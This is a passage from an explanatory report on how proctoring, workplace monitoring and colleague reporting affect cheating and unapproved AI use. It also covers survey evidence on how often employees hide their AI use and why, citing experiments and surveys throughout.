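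This objection has some force, since people who feel trusted do sometimes behave better. But proctoring doesn't imply that most students cheat, because a minority is enough to make grades unfair. Students who had to compete with cheats or inform on them did not enjoy much trust under the old arrangement either. Gordin hopes that proctors will relieve students of the pressure to watch others during their own exams. The risk is that students will then stop feeling any responsibility for one another's honesty, but reports were already below 1%, so reporting could not fall much further.

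Some alumni proposed changing the exams instead. Evans suggested allowing the internet in some exams and collecting phones at the door for others. Peter Turchi, a former professor of aerospace engineering, used to let large classes bring books and notes, so that secretly consulting them gave no advantage. Institutions do something similar when they give staff an approved AI tool. This works when the teacher doesn't mind students using help, but a teacher who needs to know what students can do unaided still has to prevent them from using it.

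### Colleagues as witnesses

An employer that relies on staff to report one another's AI use faces the same visibility problem. An approved assistant and a forbidden chatbot look much alike from the next desk, and the use may break the rules because of the document someone has just pasted in. But colleagues can talk to each other, unlike classmates in an exam, and staff who find a shortcut tend to share it, so a team often knows about unapproved use that its manager doesn't.

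Employees say they report misconduct far more often than Princeton's students do. In the 2013 National Business Ethics Survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, 41% of US workers had seen misconduct in the previous year, and 63% of those said they had reported it. Telling a supervisor counted as reporting, and that takes much less courage than starting a case before a tribunal. The survey also covered abusive behavior and other wrongs that often hurt the witness, and respondents may have overstated how often they reported.

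AI shortcuts rarely hurt the person who notices them, and often the whole team benefits. Yachison and colleagues found that students were less likely to report a cheater they were collaborating with and more likely to report one they were graded against. So an employer can probably expect few reports of undeclared drafting, and more of clearly dangerous conduct, such as a colleague putting customers' medical details into a public chatbot.

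Asking staff whether they would report a colleague is a poor way to find out. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that the characteristics of people, workplaces and offenses were more strongly related to the intention to blow the whistle than to actually doing it. There is a similar gap at Princeton, where most students in 1996 said they would report someone they didn't know well, but very few seniors in the recent surveys had reported anyone.

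Employees have reason to fear retaliation: 21% of those who had reported misconduct in the 2013 survey said they had faced it. Anonymous reporting offers some protection, but it leaves investigators with no witness to question, as at Princeton. This is easier for an employer to overcome than for a college, because a tip that names a tool or a file may be enough for the IT department to check the logs without involving the witness again.

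Shields's point about penalties applies to employers too. If a firm's policy threatens dismissal for any unapproved use, an employee who notices a harmless case has to choose between staying silent and risking a colleague's job. Graduated penalties would make it easier to speak up, and so would rules that protect people whose mistakes are reported quickly. Punishing silence may make it harder. It gives staff a reason to report on the first day, but a witness who comes forward after six months also has to admit to breaking the reporting rule.

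Managers are not necessarily better at reporting rule-breaking. Cipriano found that professors were uncomfortable reporting suspected AI use because evidence is hard to find and an accusation is serious. One, the molecular biologist Daniel Notterman, said, "I'm not interested in being a police officer". A manager whose team is meeting its deadlines has even less reason to look closely, unless the manager shares the blame for problems that go unnoticed, like the legal supervisors whom the Upper Tribunal warned.

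The easiest improvement is to ask people instead of waiting for reports. Yachison's students were seven times as likely to tell the truth when someone asked them directly. A manager can ask a team which AI tools it uses, what the approved ones can't do, and whether any client data has gone into unapproved ones. Nobody has to accuse a colleague to answer, and the firm would learn about tools that the whole team uses and no individual would think to report.

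## How being watched changes behavior

Princeton and Stanford let supervisors back into exam rooms without measuring how much this would reduce cheating. Researchers elsewhere have compared test scores with and without supervision and found that supervision often lowers scores, probably because it prevents some cheating. A few have studied employers that started, cut back or stopped monitoring their staff, and those results vary much more. In one recent experiment, people did worse work when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI.

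### Tests with and without supervision

*Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) studied an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. The course's nine sections drew their quizzes from a shared question bank, and in four sections, software filmed students during at least one quiz. The 147 students averaged 74.3% on filmed quizzes and 89.4% on unsupervised ones. After adjusting for each quiz's difficulty and length, the researchers estimated the gap at 17 points. Filmed students used about a fifth of the time allowed, while unsupervised students used about two-fifths, which would fit with some of them looking up answers.

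Nobody observed any cheating in this study, and nerves in front of a camera could explain part of the gap. The quizzes also mostly tested vocabulary, which is unusually easy to look up. A follow-up by Alessio, Malay and colleagues, *Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance*, found that the gap was larger on the hardest quizzes.

One class section of about 20 students used software that locked the browser but did not film anyone. Its students averaged 93.2%, higher than the average for students with no restrictions, though a generous instructor or a strong group could account for that. Still, a locked browser doesn't stop students from using a book or a phone, and an employer that blocks chatbots on company laptops has the same problem.

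Heard's annotated bibliography, *Mitigating Academic Dishonesty in Online Testing*, describes an experiment that tried to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of the setting. Fask, Englander and Wang (2014) randomly chose one of two sections of a course to take an ungraded practice test, and later the final exam, online and unsupervised. The other section took both in a classroom. The online students did worse on the practice test, where cheating would have gained them nothing, but better on the final. If the practice scores were honest, working alone online is a handicap, and simple comparisons of online and classroom scores may understate how much people cheat.

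Other researchers have found no gap. Heard lists a 2014 comparison of three small classes whose averages differed by tenths of a point, and a study of 250 postgraduates who had to apply ideas to business cases. The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite a 2020 meta-analysis of 49 studies with more than 100,000 test takers. Unsupervised scores averaged 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The advantage was concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to find online.

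### The spring of 2020

The most encouraging evidence for unsupervised exams comes from the start of the pandemic. American universities moved online midway through a semester in March 2020, so the same students took supervised exams before the move and unsupervised ones after it. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, compared the two sets of scores for nearly 2,000 students in 18 courses at a large Midwestern university. The correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was positive in every course. In ordinary semesters, with supervised exams throughout, the correlation between scores from the two halves of the semester was 0.74.

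Chan and Ahn were asking whether the students who did well under supervision also did well without it, though people sometimes take their result to mean that students scored about the same either way. They argued that the correlation matters more than the average, because a teacher can correct for inflated scores by making the exam harder or moving the grade boundaries. However, if every student gained ten points by looking things up, the correlation would not change.

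The averages did rise. Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, pointed out that Chan and Ahn's supplementary material shows online scores 0.4 standard deviations higher overall and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. Chan and Ahn suggested that students were calmer at home, but Newton thought cheating was a simpler explanation, and surveys support him. A review he co-wrote found that 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it.

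Both sides can be partly right, because many students may have cheated while the exams still separated strong students from weak ones. Such exams may be good enough for a teacher who grades on a curve, but a professional body that certifies everyone above a fixed mark would pass people who should have failed.

Chan and Ahn also looked for signs that weak students, who have the most reason to cheat, had gained the most, and found none. They inferred that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. They suggested it might be ineffective because a student who has skipped the lectures doesn't know enough to make good use of a textbook or a search engine during an exam.

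This explanation no longer holds, because a chatbot can answer the question itself. It also makes almost any question easy to look up, including the applied ones, where earlier researchers found no gap. According to the university's announcement, *Researchers find little evidence of cheating with online, unsupervised exams* (2023), students did not have ChatGPT when Chan and Ahn collected their data, and AI writing tools could make it much harder for instructors to evaluate students.

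### Comparisons since ChatGPT

Newer comparisons suggest that unsupervised scores are now a weaker measure of what students know. Lannin and Flinn (2025), in *Unmonitored Online Exams*, compared two sections of a psychology course that took identical in-person exams during the semester. The 153 students in one section took the final in person in spring 2022. The 160 in the other took it online and unsupervised in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The online scores were significantly higher, and earlier exams predicted the in-person final well but the online final poorly. The researchers could not tell how many students used AI, but Chan and Ahn had looked for this pattern in 2020 and not found it.

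Homework has changed similarly. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared unsupervised homework with supervised exams in three mathematics courses taught by one instructor at a university in China. Homework still partly predicted exam results in the more routine course, but the connection collapsed in the more advanced ones. Requiring handwritten solutions did not help, since students can copy a chatbot's answers by hand. The instructor had not banned AI, so the results are not necessarily evidence of cheating. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, researchers at Berkeley examined more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university and found that the share of A grades in courses heavy on writing and programming rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's launch. The increase came mainly from unsupervised homework.

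The most dramatic case is a 2026 economics course at Brown University, which Topaz and Bahl analyzed. Roberto Serrano gave his 86 students a closed-book, take-home midterm designed for two hours and allowed them eleven. They averaged 96 out of 100, though his earlier, easier midterms had averaged between 65 and 80. Serrano then announced that the final would be supervised, and that he would void the midterm if the two sets of grades did not roughly match. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine skipped the final. The remaining 59 had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final.

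Even if a harder final or nerves had lowered everyone's score, students who did better on the midterm should still have done better on the final. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.06. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which nobody had cheated and found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. They concluded that something had almost entirely removed the link between the two scores. Answers written by AI would do this, but so would a final that tested substantially different skills.

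Serrano also found that many students had proved one result with the same roundabout argument that ChatGPT produced when he gave it the question. Widespread AI use therefore seems the most likely explanation, but no one can tell from the scores which students used it, and Topaz and Bahl warn against punishing anyone based on them. According to press reports, about 22 of the 27 students who left had perfect midterms, so even before the supervised exam took place, its announcement may have affected the students with the most to hide.

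Princeton held 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, according to Topaz and Bahl.

### When accountants cheat

Workers as well as students look up answers. Alessio and colleagues note that the researchers who planted a website to catch students in India cheating also set tasks for contract workers recruited online. Of these workers, 20% cheated, compared with 26% to 34% of the students.

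Accountants take tests throughout their careers, and their employers and professional bodies have had trouble preventing cheating. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm EY $100 million after staff had shared answers to professional exams, including the ethics exam for certified public accountants, and the firm had misled investigators. With AI, staff can now cheat without a colleague's help. In early 2026 it emerged that KPMG's Australian firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training material to an AI tool to answer an internal test on using AI. The firm had caught more than two dozen staff using AI to cheat on internal tests since July 2025.

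The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants had allowed candidates to take its exams at home since the pandemic, with supervisors watching remotely. It stopped this in March 2026 in all but exceptional cases, because cheating methods were advancing faster than its safeguards. A webcam shows a candidate's face and only part of the room, so the candidate can keep a second device out of view.

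These cases matter to any employer that teaches its AI policy through an online course with a quiz. Staff can pass the quiz by pasting the questions into a chatbot, so their certificates are weak evidence that they know the rules. A short conversation with a manager would be harder to fake.

### Monitoring at work

Employers have to decide whether to monitor people all year, not just for the few hours of an exam. Nagin, the criminologist who reviewed the research on deterrence, and the economists James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor published an experiment in 2002 that tested what happens when monitoring weakens. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the 768 participants worked for an American telemarketing company, asking people to donate to a nonprofit. They earned more for each pledge, which tempted some to record pledges that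 nobody had made. The company called a sample of donors back to check, and the researchers varied how many of the false pledges the employees heard about.

When monitoring weakened, some employees cheated much more, but many did not. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, those who took advantage tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. They may have cheated because they felt badly treated, or complained of bad treatment to excuse their cheating. Either way, the same workforce included both people whom norm-based governance relies on and people whom verification-based governance is meant to stop.

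Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied software that flags signs of theft in restaurants' sales records, such as a bill that a server cancels after the customer has paid in cash. The 392 restaurants in their data belonged to five companies that installed the software at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those that did not have it yet. Theft that the software could identify fell by about a fifth. Revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the reduction in theft could explain, and most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently, not from new hires.

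One explanation is that servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling, which earned them larger tips. If so, the software worked well partly because staff could make up the lost income honestly, much as employees can use a good approved chatbot in place of a blocked one. The restaurants are also a favorable case for monitoring, since hardly anyone thinks stealing from the till is acceptable.

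Hospital hand-washing is a closer match to AI use, because caregivers who skip it usually mean no harm. They are busy, and a nurse can have up to 100 occasions to wash in one 12-hour shift. In a study of 35 hospitals, caregivers washed on 43% of occasions at the start of a shift and 35% at the end.

Staats, Dai and colleagues (2019) studied hospitals that gave caregivers badges recording each time they used a sanitizer dispenser. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that the data covered more than 5,200 caregivers in 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years. Dispenser use jumped when the tracking began, while caregivers without badges did not change their habits. Use among badged caregivers kept rising for 20 months and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above the level before tracking. The researchers calculated that the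 decline would take ten years to erase the gain.

Some units stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. In those units, use fell below its level before the program. Staats and colleagues suspect that three years of tracking had crowded out the caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands. But the hospitals did not choose at random which units would stop, and units that gave up tracking may have had managers who cared less about hygiene. Staff may also have taken the end of tracking as a sign that hand-washing mattered less. Under any of these explanations, an employer that stops tracking risks ending up with worse compliance than before it started.

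Thiel and colleagues (2022) found that monitoring can make people more likely to cheat. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions and working slowly on purpose. The survey could not show that monitoring caused this, because employers may monitor people they already distrust. So the researchers gave 200 employees tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored half cheated more and felt less responsible for their own conduct, as though it were now the supervisor's job to keep them honest. The effect was weaker among people who thought they were being treated fairly.

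This need not contradict the restaurant study, because the two concern different kinds of monitoring. Software that looks for canceled bills makes one kind of theft riskier, whatever servers feel about it. General surveillance can annoy people without making any particular breach much easier to find. If the model in the case for checking is right, that kind of monitoring makes people less reluctant to break a rule and barely raises their chance of being caught.

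Ravid and colleagues' meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. On average, monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (-0.01) and a weak one with greater stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and kept it less intrusive. These averages cover many kinds of monitoring and measure how well people worked, not whether they followed rules. They are a good reason not to monitor staff to make them more productive, but they don't show whether monitoring can stop people from uploading customer files.

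### Making AI use visible

None of these studies involved AI at work, but Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what happens when an evaluator can see how much a person relies on AI. The workers in his experiment broke no rule by using AI, which was part of the job, and they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be.

Almog hired 450 experienced American freelancers through Upwork and kept the data of 449. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each choice, the worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. None of them was that accurate alone. The job paid $10, and the company said it would invite 30% of workers back for a similar $20 job, guided by scores from a human resources specialist.

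Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. The first knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The second knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The third knew this too, and was also told that Almog's company had assured the specialist of every candidate's strong record. The last two groups behaved almost identically, so the table combines them.

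| | AI reliance hidden | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

In a batch of 50 images, workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer about two fewer times than workers whose reliance was hidden, and got between one and two more answers wrong. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but their first-answer accuracy was not significantly different, and they were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. When Almog randomly canceled 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden, their gains from the AI fell to almost exactly the level of the workers whose reliance was visible. The workers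 with visible reliance had turned down useful advice more or less indiscriminately.

Almog explains this with a rule. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence is below the AI's 85%. But if an evaluator deducts some amount *λ* (lambda) for each switch, in the same units as accuracy, switching is worthwhile only when confidence is below 85% minus *λ*.

To find out how large the penalty might be, Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers to act as evaluators and score 20 profiles, each showing a worker's accuracy and reliance on AI. They had a reason to choose well, because they earned more if the person they were matched with got more answers right. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each additional point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than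 one more wrong answer did. By this measure, someone who was right 80% of the time and switched on half the images would score slightly below someone who was right 70% of the time and switched on a fifth of them.

Under Almog's rule, the 0.36 means that a worker benefits from switching to the AI's answer only when their confidence in their own is below 49%. A worker who is 60% sure would gain 25 points of expected accuracy by taking the AI's advice but lose 36 points in the evaluator's assessment.

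The evaluators had little reason to impose this penalty, because the next job came with the same AI and a worker's final accuracy already included whatever the AI would contribute. Of the 70 evaluators whose individual scores showed a clear effect of AI reliance, 69 penalized it, even though all of them had just worked with their own reliance visible. Because the evaluators were fellow workers, Almog's estimate reflects what workers expect and would do themselves. A human resources professional might be more or less severe.

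Almog thinks workers mainly feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. He let each of them choose a quality to emphasize in public feedback. When the feedback was going to show whether they had relied on the AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 11.9% when it would not reveal how much they had relied on it. The instructions had reminded the first group that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which probably pushed some of them toward that answer. About 30% of the workers Almog asked wanted the AI information left out of their feedback, so he removed it for everyone.

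The reassurance about workers' records also failed. Some workers said it had raised the specialist's expectations, so they used less AI to try to meet them. This should worry managers who plan to tell staff they won't think less of them for using the approved assistant. But the freelancers had never met the specialist and were doing a half-hour job, while an employee has months to see whether colleagues who use AI openly still get promoted.

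Labeling images is a narrow task, and the AI in Almog's experiment did it better than any of the workers, so ignoring the AI was nearly always a mistake. Some extra reluctance to rely on AI might improve results in work where chatbots are often confidently wrong. But the workers' reluctance was not selective, and nothing suggests that being watched would by itself make people more discerning in other work.

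### What makes monitoring work

Monitoring worked best where employers watched for a specific act that staff already accepted as wrong or as part of the job, such as servers pocketing cash or nurses cleaning their hands. The specialist in Almog's study could see a quantity with no agreed right level, so workers guessed that less was better. This is another reason to check what leaves the company's systems rather than how often each person opens the approved chatbot.

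People's reactions to monitoring depend on whether they think it is fair, so the reason for it matters. The telemarketers who exploited weaker checks tended to feel badly treated, and Thiel's participants cheated less under surveillance when they thought the treatment was fair. A firm can easily and believably explain that a filter exists to keep clients' medical details private, but the explanation stops being believable if the firm later uses the same records to rank staff by effort.

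Who sees the records may matter as much. The workers in Almog's study changed their behavior because of someone who would influence whether they got more work. An employer could show the logs to the security team but not to the managers who decide on promotions. Almog suggests making individual choices less visible, though he did not test an arrangement like this. The drawback is that a manager who needs to know whether an analyst wrote a report unaided would have to ask.

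Monitoring also gives people a reason to hide their AI use. Almog's freelancers had no way to use the AI secretly, so they used it less, but an employee can use AI on a phone without being seen. The worker who is 60% sure of an answer loses by taking the AI's advice in view of the evaluator, but keeps the full 25-point gain by taking it unseen. The more a manager looks down on AI use, the larger the reward for hiding it, and the less reliably the company's logs measure how much AI its staff use.

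Employers should also think about how they would end monitoring. In the hospital units that stopped tracking individuals, staff washed their hands less than they had before tracking began. If a firm logs AI use for a trial year and then cancels the program to save money, its staff could likewise become less careful with client data than they were at the start.

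## How much AI use at work is hidden, and why

In the largest survey to ask employees whether they hide their AI use, 61% of those who use AI at work said they had avoided revealing it, and 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. The two groups overlap only partly, so a good deal of hidden use breaks no rule. Experiments suggest that people hide their use partly because others often think less of someone who uses AI, though perhaps not in workplaces where nearly everyone does.

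### The largest survey

Both figures come from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, matching each national sample to the population by age, gender and region. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped fund the study, but the team ran it independently. The answers are nearly two years old, and there seems to be no 2026 edition.

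The table sorts the answers by the kind of use they describe.

| What people who use AI at work said | Share | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Used free public AI tools | 70% | Unapproved, unless the employer allows them |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | Could be any kind |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 48% | Often prohibited |
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 44% | Prohibited |
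| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 61% | Concealed, if deliberate |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 55% | Concealed, if deliberate |

These percentages are shares of AI users. Since 27% of the working respondents never use AI at work, 44% of users is about 32% of the workforce. The figures also include people who hid their AI use or broke a policy only rarely. Counting only those who did so at least sometimes, 42% of users avoided revealing their AI use and 31% broke a policy.

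At least 17% of users hid their AI use without ever breaking a policy, since 61% hid it and 44% broke a policy. Fear of punishment for a breach cannot explain their secrecy. Approved tools also don't always replace public ones. Among users, 42% had a tool from their employer and 70% used free public tools, so at least 12% used both.

Breaches were most common among people whose employer had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among people who didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because a ban turns harmless uses into breaches. For example, asking ChatGPT to summarize a news article breaks the rules at a company with a ban but may be allowed elsewhere. Employers may also ban AI because they have already had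 trouble with it, and only 6% of respondents reported a ban.

The 67% is in one way surprisingly low. Anyone who uses generative AI at a company that bans it is breaking the rule, so nearly all of them should have said yes. Some who didn't say yes may use only other kinds of AI, but some may not have wanted to admit breaking the rule.

### How wording moves the numbers

Figures from surveys by companies that sell AI or security software are harder to interpret. One of the most quoted is a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn. Canale and Soulis report that 78% of AI users in the survey brought their own tools to work, and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites the same survey for the claims that 78% of the knowledge workers surveyed brought their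 own tools and that 53% of employees do not disclose their AI use to their employers.

These claims are different. Only 75% of knowledge workers in the survey used AI at work, so 78% of AI users is about 59% of all knowledge workers. Also, someone who is reluctant to admit using AI may still admit it when a manager asks.

Canale and Soulis quote a security vendor's claim that companies' security programs detect roughly a third of their "real AI footprint", but it isn't clear whether that footprint counts people, programs or uploads. The vendor also sells help in finding the rest, so it has a reason to make the footprint sound large. Managers' guesses are higher still. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* draws on interviews at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, where one leader put unapproved use at "close to 80 or 90% of people".

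Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, found that 112 of 180 chatbot users (62%) had at some time kept their use secret. The similarity to the Melbourne survey's 61% means little, because the study was small and, unlike that survey, let participants describe hiding chatbot use from anyone, including people outside work.

The word "avoided" is also ambiguous, because it covers employees who lie to a manager about using AI and perhaps those who never thought it worth mentioning. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* and grouped them by how they dealt with clients. The largest group, 16 people, told clients about AI only if asked, while just three people said they would not disclose it at all. Most of the freelancers who stayed quiet did so because AI had become so ordinary that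 raising it felt unnecessary or awkward. If employees are similar, the 61% figure greatly overstates deliberate concealment.

### Asking without making people confess

People also underreport embarrassing behavior, even in anonymous surveys, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that their survey may understate misuse. If a fifth of the people who had broken a policy denied it, the true figure would be 55% instead of the reported 44%.

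Surveys can also undercount misuse, because people who don't know their employer's policy can only guess whether they have broken it. Employees with AI training reported more inappropriate or careless use than those without (63% against 46%), perhaps partly because training taught them to recognize it. At Princeton, too, some seniors must have used banned AI without counting it as cheating.

Researchers can reduce the incentive to lie by making each answer ambiguous. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first such method in 1965, and *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains its modern form, randomized response. Suppose an employer asks staff whether they have put client data into an unapproved chatbot. Each person flips a coin, says yes on heads whatever the truth is, and answers truthfully on tails. Because nobody else sees the coin, a yes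 doesn't prove that the person shared client data.

The employer can still work out *t*, the true share of people who have done it. Half the staff say yes automatically and the other half say yes at the true rate, so the share who say yes is *y* = 0.5 + 0.5*t*, which means *t* = 2*y* − 1. If 65% say yes, the true share is 30%. Someone who says yes then has a 46% chance of having done it (30 out of 65), which is too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone.

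This privacy reduces precision. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. In a firm of 100 people, an estimate of 30% could mean a true figure from about 11% to 49%. The method also relies on people following the instructions, and an innocent employee who gets heads may not want to say yes. If one in ten of the people who get heads says no, the share of yeses falls to 60% and the estimate drops from 30% to 20%.

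*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) describes an alternative, the list experiment, chosen partly because people trust it more than randomized response and it is easier to run online. One group of employees might see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and report how many are true of them, but not which. A second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the second group have done the sensitive thing.

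The estimate is valid only if researchers assign people to the groups at random, the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the other statements, and nobody lies about the total. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, one of which contains the sensitive statement, so researchers get more information from each person.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, applied this design to AI use among paid participants in online studies. In July 2026 they recruited 2,500 adults through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with participants. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and put the same statement to the other 1,996 in a double list. Comparing the two sets of answers gives an estimate of how many people hide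 their AI use when asked directly.

The question covers any help from AI at any time, including help that a study allowed, so it measures AI use rather than rule-breaking. It also counts people, whereas the title's conclusion is about submissions. Someone who used AI in only one of 200 submissions would truthfully answer yes. Similar research on employees' unapproved AI use doesn't seem to exist, so nobody knows how far the 44% is from the true figure.

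A simpler indirect method is to ask people what they have seen others do. In the Melbourne survey, 63% had seen or heard of colleagues using AI inappropriately, while 47% admitted doing so themselves. The gap suggests some underreporting but doesn't show how much, because several people may have heard about the same colleague.

### How people judge AI users

People who hide their AI use often expect others to think less of them for it, and experiments suggest they are right. Reif and colleagues (2025) found that people judged AI users to be less competent and less motivated than others, and judged heavy users more harshly than light ones. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen preregistered experiments on tasks from data analysis to creative writing. Evaluators placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who didn't, even when the disclosed use was only proofreading.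 The penalty was smaller among evaluators who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

The experiments above measured opinions, whereas *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to punish AI users. First, 143 people counted emojis in five picture grids, with a bonus of 20 pence for each correct answer. Some could click a button to see an AI's answer, which was always right. Then 491 people from a representative British sample each received 40 pence and could spend some of it to destroy the bonuses of people who had got all five right. Each penny spent destroyed five pence. Spenders gained nothing by doing this and kept the rest of their 40 pence.

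Each participant made this choice for a range of cases and was told how often the worker had used the AI. In some cases the experimenters had recorded the number, and in others the worker had reported it.

| Tasks done with AI | Bonus destroyed, recorded use | Bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
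| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus even when the worker had no access to AI, so some of the destruction was spite unrelated to AI use. When the worker had used AI for every task, half of participants destroyed 20% of the bonus or less, but a harsher minority raised the average to 36%.

The last column shows why someone might lie. Workers who admitted using AI for all five tasks lost 32% of their bonus on average, while those who claimed not to have used it lost 11.5%. Lying therefore saved about 21 pence per pound of bonus, provided nobody could check. Niszczota and Grützner emphasize that people punished claims of no AI use slightly more than recorded non-use, presumably because they doubted the claims, but the difference was under two percentage points, far too small to remove the incentive to lie.

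The game differs from office life in three ways. The workers had to say something, whereas most people who hide AI use stay silent. Counting emojis takes only effort, so a worker who clicked a button skipped the whole job, whereas an analyst who drafts a report with AI still has to decide what it should say. Participants punished anonymous strangers, who could not retaliate as a colleague can.

Suppose that disclosing AI use harms an employee's reputation by some amount *D*, and that hiding it does a larger harm *E*, but only if the employee is found out, which happens with probability *q*. Hiding it is then the better choice whenever *q* × *E* is less than *D*. If being found out is three times as harmful as disclosing, hiding is the better choice as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. An employer can make disclosure the better choice by making discovery more likely or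 by reducing *D*, which requires no surveillance.

### Where everyone uses AI

One recent experiment suggests that *D* can fall close to zero. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. For each reviewer, the researchers randomly varied whether a note said the code's author had used AI and whether the author was junior or very senior.

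The AI note had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or the author's competence or laziness, or on whether they would recommend the author for a job. Reviewers did rate the same code as less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. In a separate study of a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent. The Microsoft result was precise enough to rule out an effect that large.

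The reviewers' own habits probably explain the difference. Among the Microsoft engineers, 97.8% used AI to generate code. At the Chinese company, only 41% of reviewers had adopted it, and the penalty came entirely from those who hadn't. Niszczota and Grützner likewise found that frequent chatbot users increased their punishment less as the other person's AI use rose.

The Microsoft study has its own limits. Microsoft sells AI tools and employs most of the researchers. They did not check whether reviewers had noticed the AI note in the short message describing the code. At least some had, since 28 of 238 comments on the labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the unlabeled code. Almog's evaluators had all worked with AI themselves and still marked people down for relying on it, but they saw how much each person had used it, not just whether they had. An employer that wants disclosure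 might therefore do better to ask whether someone used AI for a task than to publish a running total of each person's use.

The opinions of people around them may influence whether workers disclose AI use more than how they feel about their own work. For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. Some were proud of their work but would still be careful about admitting that AI had helped. Others would tell colleagues but not clients. There can also be pressure to favor AI. One lecturer would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who were "in love with AI". The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from highly educated people who used AI heavily, so it can illustrate these motives but not show how common they are.

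### Unclear rules

Much hidden use starts with rules that staff cannot interpret. When Hwang and colleagues compared 100 freelancers with 145 clients, 26% of the clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of the freelancers said they would. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI use in the work, though the clients were much less sure that they could. Some freelancers also took a client's silence as consent.

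Written policies did not solve this. The researchers showed clients' policies to another 100 freelancers, who thought restrictive policies allowed more AI use than the clients intended and permissive policies allowed less. Some policies headed "no AI" still allowed it for administrative work or drafting. Others told workers to use "common sense", or banned AI for sensitive topics without saying what those were. Freelancers who had previously worked under an explicit AI policy interpreted the clients' policies more accurately, which suggests that people can learn to read them.

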